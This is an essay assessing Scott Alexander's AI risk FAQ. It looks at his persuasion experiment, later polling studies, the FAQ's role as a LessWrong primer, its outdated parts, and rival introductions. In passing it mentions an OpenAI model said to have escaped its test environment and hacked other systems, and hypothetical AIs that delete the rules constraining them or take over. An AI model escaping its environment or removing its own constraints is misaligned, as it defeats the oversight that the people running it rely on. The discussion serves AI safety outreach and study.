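Many Slate Star Codex readers had already met instrumental convergence, the current name for the Omohundro goals, on Alexander's blog. By comparison, 63% of the 111 AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) had either never heard of the idea or knew only the term. One commenter thought the FAQ was at a disadvantage because it repeated arguments these readers already knew, while Urban's essay was more of a novelty.

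### Politeness and the ten-point scale

Readers could usually tell whether their essay was about AI risk, and they knew Alexander was running the experiment. The commenter suntzuanime suspected that some had answered out of politeness, and asked whether the result would hold up "if someone less beloved than you tried to run it". Alexander replied that the disguise had worked better than one might think, since several people in the placebo group had asked what their essay had to do with AI. He had also withheld the pretest from half the sample so that they would have no earlier number to raise. He hoped to ask all the readers again in a year, when they might have forgotten which essay they had read.

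Suntzuanime still objected that people may really become more willing to endorse a claim while someone is pressing it on them, and that leaving out the pretest does not prevent this. Another participant admitted that she felt obliged to raise her scores, because otherwise she would have looked "unacceptably unswayed by argument". The result after a month partly answers these concerns, because by then she had forgotten her earlier numbers and no one had just given her an essay, although Alexander was still the one asking the questions.

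It's also unclear how large a change half a point represents. One participant didn't know what a concern level of 3 meant. Another complained that the likelihood scales ran only from "very unlikely" to "very likely", so a 1 could mean 14% or one in ten thousand. On the questions he checked, 15 to 20% of people chose one end or the other. The groups can still be compared because they all used the same scale, but nobody can convert the 0.5 into a change in probability.

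It remains unclear whether the arguments themselves changed readers' minds. The essays differed greatly in length and style, and readers complained bitterly about some of them, yet all four had about the same effect. One commenter concluded that the essays had merely brought AI risk to people's attention and that their arguments had no effect. Another thought that essays for almost any position would have worked as well. Carroll's essay can't rule this out, since it controls for reading an essay but not for reading one about AI risk. Alexander would have needed another group to read a bad argument for the same conclusion.

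### Later tests on the general public

Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, later tried roughly that. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes their four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated again. One argument was a decoy. The researchers introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

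In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3%. The decoy ranked third from bottom at raising estimates but third from top in how compelling people found it. This supports the suspicion that people often respond to being given an argument, regardless of its content. But the poll was small and informal, and a few sentences give an argument much less chance to persuade than the FAQ's 27 minutes.

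AI Impacts also found that arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did better than arguments like Alexander's, about a powerful new agent with bad goals. In the first poll, which listed counterarguments to each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it. Alexander also raises objections throughout the FAQ, but he answers each one, and AI Impacts did not test counterarguments presented with answers.

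The best-controlled of the later studies used even shorter texts. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, along with their opening lines, and a control group read none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses.

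A quarter of a point out of five is about the same share of the scale as Alexander's half point out of ten. The questions and the people were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a long essay shifts survey answers little more than a handful of headlines does. The essay may still improve readers' understanding, or its effect may last longer. Neither study measured understanding, and Hoes and Gilardi reported no follow-up.

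Weaker study designs give more impressive numbers. In a 2025 pilot reported in *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. He had no control group and no pretest. Participants judged their own change, choosing from a scale with one option for less concern and three for more. Given the 50.4% in Alexander's placebo group, 79% is not very surprising. The text closest to the FAQ, on literal goals and the subgoals that follow from them, had the smallest effect, and a story about people gradually losing control had the largest. These differences could be due to chance.

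Campaigners have begun to test which AI topics move the public, and superintelligence does badly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had 1,063 Americans choose repeatedly between messages about AI. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. This measured which messages people preferred, but people can still be persuaded by a message they find less compelling than others. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a consultancy's report on its own focus groups, the narrative that worked with both conservatives and liberals began with present harms such as lost jobs, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then reached future disasters. Alexander starts the FAQ with superintelligence, and in 2016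 he had few incidents like the OpenAI one to start with instead.

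## Its use as a first reading, and what the FAQ format does

Alexander concluded from his experiment that people might as well send their friends Tim Urban's essay, but some kept sending the FAQ. Raemon, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, commented on the FAQ that it was now his "go-to" for explaining the basics of AI safety in a reasonable number of words. He added that readers who wanted the nuances would still need Bostrom's book or the forum's long core essays. When someone asked in 2023 whether he still used the FAQ, he said he did for laymen, but wished for a more up-to-date one.

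### A primer for new contributors

By then LessWrong's moderators had a second use for the FAQ, as preparation for people who wanted to post about AI. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people joined the forum to write about AI. Traffic doubled in a year, and the quality of first posts fell. In April 2023 the moderators opened a discussion of what to do, and one of them wrote that posts about AI would have to meet a higher standard because there were so many. The same moderator recommended the FAQ as "a good primer to make sure you understand the basics".

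The same moderator wanted newcomers to know instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Alexander explains both ideas without naming them, so a newcomer who had read only the FAQ would still need to learn the terms.

It was still a sensible choice, because Alexander had already answered many of the posts that the moderators were tired of reading. Their draft list of common mistakes included plans for an AI that does nothing, which they called "a very expensive rock" because other people will still build AIs that do things. Alexander makes much the same point about a superintelligence locked in a cave. The list also included plans to give an AI some helpful-sounding instruction in English without explaining how to make it comply, and he addresses those in two answers. Another participant mentioned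 new users who ask why nobody can just unplug a dangerous computer, which is the FAQ's question 5.1. LessWrong's core readings run to over half a million words, so asking a newcomer to start with the FAQ, a 27-minute read, is a much smaller demand.

Soon afterwards the moderators began to publish rejected submissions, along with their reasons for rejecting them. One standard reason, according to *[New] Rejected Content Section*, is "Low Quality or 101-Level AI Content". The moderators suggest that these writers read more and link to a page called *AI Alignment Intro Materials*, which listed the FAQ second in December 2025.

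The FAQ is an odd fit for that page. The page's editors describe its material as "inward facing", meant for people who already accept that AI risk is a problem and want to improve their skills, and they keep a separate category for material aimed at the public. Alexander wrote for people who doubt that there is a problem. The page also lists career guides and a technical course from Google DeepMind's alignment team. The FAQ teaches no research skills, but it can show a would-be contributor which objections already have well-known replies. It is less helpful on language models, which newcomers in 2023 mostly wanted to discuss.

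Requiring people to read a persuasive text before they join a debate also carries a risk, since agreement with it could become the real test. One moderator wrote that there was "something sketchy" about rejecting criticism and worried about groupthink, but added that much of the criticism repeated old arguments. Another participant wanted the forum to welcome people who challenged its basic assumptions and to turn away only those who hadn't looked up the usual replies. The FAQ suits that policy fairly well, because a critic who has read it can say which answer they think fails and why.

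### What has gone out of date

LessWrong's editors have added two notes to the FAQ. The first, at the top, warns readers that the FAQ is several years old and doesn't cover systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, but calls it "still a solid layman's introduction". The second follows the answer in which Alexander writes that no AI could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. The editors point out that GPT-4 can write programs and poetry and scores better than 89% of people on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. The LSAT, an American law school entrance exam, includes a reading comprehension section. The notes are also becoming dated, since AI companies have released several generations of stronger models since GPT-4.

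Alexander's count of three full-time organisations and a few dozen researchers is just as dated. The FAQ ends by sending interested readers to the website of one of the three, the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in 2024. Another, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in 2023 that it would turn to public communication. The field has since grown far beyond his figures. *AI Alignment Intro Materials* links to work by Google DeepMind, the testing organisation Apollo Research and the training programme MATS, as well as to a "cheat sheet" for telling alignment organisations apart.

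In an FAQ, the questions become outdated as well. Question 2 complains that AIs "aren't as smart as rats", which few people who have used a chatbot would say now. They might ask instead whether a program trained to predict text can want anything, or whether today's safety training already solves the problem. Alexander could not have anticipated those questions in 2016. New readers who find other people's doubts addressed instead of their own have less reason to keep reading.

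The most serious omission is how companies make AI. Alexander writes of programmers who give a machine its goal, and says that computers do exactly what people tell them. Modern developers train a large network instead of writing its goals by hand, and they can only partly predict its behaviour. *Resources for Chapter 2*, a page from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, is devoted to this difference, under the heading "Grown, Not Crafted". Yudkowsky and Soares are at least as worried as Alexander, so the correction doesn't make the danger go away. But a newcomer who relies on the FAQ alone will get a wrong idea of where an AI's goals come from, and will be poorly prepared to argue with anyone who has trained one.

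### Where reading lists put it

AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?* lists well over a hundred texts, courses and videos. As of August 2026, the FAQ is near the bottom, under "Misc", on a line with one other FAQ. Its age may be why it isn't among the top six recommendations. The compilers warn that some of the older introductions need updating, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* because it has little on modern deep learning. Length isn't the reason, since the top six take between ten minutes and six hours to read.

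Two of the FAQ's rivals from the 2016 experiment have better places on the list. The compilers put Urban's and Michael Cohen's essays among the longer introductions, though both are about as old as the FAQ. They also include an earlier Alexander essay, "No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work", among the shorter ones. These positions aren't strong evidence of the compilers' preferences, since they may have wanted to keep two FAQs together.

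The FAQ is not on *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment*, a list from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. In July 2026, the oldest item on the list was from 2021. 80,000 Hours chose the readings for their influence on the current debate rather than to explain the basics to a beginner.

*AI 2027*, which Alexander wrote with four others, is second on that list. It is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI companies automate AI research and soon reach human-level AI and beyond. The FAQ had illustrated the same idea, in answer to a sceptic's question, with an imaginary machine whose breakthroughs accelerate. *AI 2027* is a dated story with forecasts that readers can check against events. 80,000 Hours thinks events will probably move more slowly than in the scenario, and its authors published new timeline estimates in April 2026.

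### What the form does well

Several participants in the 2016 experiment preferred the FAQ's style to that of the other essays. One commenter on Slate Star Codex had shown it to a few friends, who liked how it dealt with worries people have when they first hear about AI risk. Another thought it filled a gap because Urban's and Cohen's essays were not very sober.

The FAQ format lets Alexander raise a sceptic's objection as soon as it arises, whereas an essayist usually has to finish a line of argument first. For example, the question about the lone human among lions comes straight after the claim it challenges, so a reader who already had a similar doubt gets an answer before it grows.

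The form also makes it easy to concede a point openly. Of the six answers that Alexander opens with a one-word verdict, three begin "Yes", two "Maybe" and one "No". Two of the yeses agree with the sceptic, one that a superintelligence would understand that people don't want it to cure cancer by killing everyone, and the other that researchers can test a weak AI first. Alexander then explains why neither fact is enough. These concessions may disarm a reader who expects a lecture, and they are more accurate than flat denials.

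Each answer has its own number, so a reader can skip to one or send it to a friend in the middle of an argument, but some answers are hard to follow alone. The question about switching the machine off starts from a superintelligence that is calculating digits of pi and has begun to take over the world, which makes little sense to anyone who skipped the previous answer. The reply then relies on "Part III" for the claim that containment fails. A reader who jumps straight to this question, as many will, sees the conclusion without most of its support.

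### Wrong guesses and missing questions

An author who states the reader's objections can get them wrong. In his essay for the experiment, Lyle Cantor described an AI that turns the world into paperclips, supposed that the reader would expect it to realise how stupid this was, and asked, "But why do you think that?" One reader, who had grown up on science fiction, did not think that, felt that Cantor was talking down to her, and stopped reading. Cantor replied on Slate Star Codex that he had assumed most people would raise this objection, and that answering it might well persuade those who did. But he agreed that it seemed rude to tell people what they were thinking.

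Alexander's question 4.1, whether superintelligences would be smart enough to avoid silly mistakes, is nearly the same, but he doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular. A reader who never had the thought can take it as somebody else's question and move on. The FAQ format therefore makes a wrong guess about the reader's thoughts matter less, at least when a sensible person might ask the question.

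The FAQ format doesn't help with questions that the author leaves out. Cohen's website gives some idea of what those might be, because he later posted how many people visited each page where he answers an objection. Of the 349 visitors to his main page, 16 opened "Why are some experts not concerned?", more than opened any other answer to an objection. Alexander lists eminent people who are worried and quotes one who isn't, Andrew Ng, but he never asks why they disagree. Nine of Cohen's visitors opened the page about an AI that only satisfies a goal instead of maximising it, and seven opened the one about building many AIs so that none could dominate. The FAQ has no question on either. The numbers are tiny, and the order of Cohen's links may have affected them, but these are all reasonable questions.

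Alexander's FAQ probably also benefits from keeping its answers on the main page, where readers see every objection and reply unless they skip them. Cohen's eleven objection pages had 103 visits in total, so most of his readers can't have opened any of them.

The FAQ also has gaps in its definitions. A commenter who had read the draft complained that "human level AI" was very poorly defined, since machines already beat people at Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but were nowhere near setting goals of their own. Alexander defines superintelligence but doesn't say what intelligence is. Other commenters on the experiment wondered whether a machine had to be conscious to count as intelligent, and the FAQ has no question about that either.

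### Other ways to write one

An older primer, Luke Muehlhauser's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* for MIRI, does cover those points. Muehlhauser defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and explains that a machine could be highly intelligent without being conscious. He also reports more disagreement than Alexander does. Alongside the optimistic forecasts, he mentions a 2006 conference where 41% of participants thought machines would never reach human-level intelligence.

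Much of the argument is the same in both. Muehlhauser's AI also deletes the rule that constrains it, or builds a new machine without the rule. He also considers making harm avoidance part of the AI's goal instead of adding it as a rule, an option Alexander doesn't discuss. He objects that nobody can define harm well enough. If it means pain, for example, the AI could rewire people so that they feel none.

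Muehlhauser writes for a student. His FAQ covers brain emulation, cognitive enhancement and brain-computer interfaces before it gets to any danger, and it includes over sixty numbered references and lists of further reading. It is easier to check than Alexander's FAQ but harder to finish. Someone who already wants to study the subject would be better off with Muehlhauser's, but a doubtful friend would probably give up long before the section on safety.

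Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, gives the sceptic a much stronger role in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (June 2023). He wrote that he was clarifying the arguments for himself first, because he would really like somebody to convince him not to worry. His sceptic speaks in whole paragraphs and sounds like a colleague. In one question, the sceptic compares research to climbing a mountain and finding another behind it, and asks why AI should be different. Bengio's answer begins "Very true". When the sceptic suggests that nobody can regulate a technology before understanding it, Bengio replies that he used to think exactly the same.

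He also asks readers to estimate four probabilities before they start:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if so, somebody will deliberately tell one to do something catastrophic.
- **C:** if so, somebody will give one instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

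The chance of catastrophe is then roughly A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D). A reader who puts A at 50%, B and C at 20% each and D at 80% gets 3.6%. Raising D to 98% lowers the result to 0.36%, so it depends heavily on this reader's faith in existing defences. The formula treats B and C as independent, which is doubtful, because a society careless enough to allow one would probably allow the other. Still, people who do the exercise find the step they disagree with, and Bengio suggests doing it again after reading his answers. Alexander asked for something similar in his experiment, but the FAQ has no numbers for a reader to fill in.

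Bengio's answers have dated quickly as well. He used Auto-GPT, a program from early 2023, to show how easily people could turn a chatbot into an agent. About a year later, he wrote *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* after many debates, including several with his friend and fellow AI researcher Yann LeCun.

### Many authors or one

AISafety.info is a FAQ meant to stay current. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started the project under the name Stampy. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch* describes the project's aim as a single resource for all audiences, whether they need an introduction, answers to objections or a way into research. This aim includes both purposes that LessWrong gave Alexander's FAQ. Paid editors spent three months at a time improving the material. The site launched with 280 answers and now has over 300, which the team keeps revising.

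Readers can also supply the questions. The project ran monthly threads where beginners could ask anything. In one of them, somebody found it remarkable how little people worried about AI said about the concrete ways it might destroy the world. Several others agreed, and the team pointed them to a new answer on how a superintelligence could use the internet to take over the physical world, and asked what was missing from it. For questions that no editor has answered, a chatbot searches a chosen set of AI safety texts and uses a language model to summarise what it finds, with links. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* says that it will sometimes make things up, which is a drawback for beginners because they are the least likely to notice.

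About ten months after Raemon wished for a newer introduction, a reader asked him whether one existed yet. The reader thought the lack of one was a red flag, and that people might be struggling to argue well for AI risk because the case was weak. Raemon replied that people had written plenty of similar things, including Stampy, but that none filled quite the same niche. He liked the FAQ in large part for Alexander's prose. He felt awkward about copying it and changing parts, and writing something as good from scratch would take a lot of skill. He thought it might be best if Alexander updated it himself.

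The reader found Stampy shallow, "even more so than this FAQ". That is partly because its articles are short. Four that appeared on LessWrong in April 2025 argue that AI is advancing fast, may reach human level soon, won't stop there and may then go quickly to superintelligence. They cover much the same ground as Alexander's second question and take about two minutes each to read. Anyone who wants more can follow the links, but has to put the case together from pieces by different people. Alexander returns to the same cancer cure and the same digits of pi in answer after answer, so he can meet each new objection with an example the reader already knows. Several hundred separate articles can't easily do that. As for the red flag, AISafety.info's long reading list shows that many people are willing to make the case, but not that any of them make it well.

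Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as one continuous argument, and MIRI's communications team put together a web page of common questions for each chapter. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers not to read these pages straight through, and invite them to submit a question if something important is missing. This is the closest thing to a successor to Alexander's FAQ, but readers need a whole book to get what his FAQ covers in a 27-minute read. A reviewer for Lawfare, a site about law and national security, noted the extensive online resources but still thought the book's central claim was unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.
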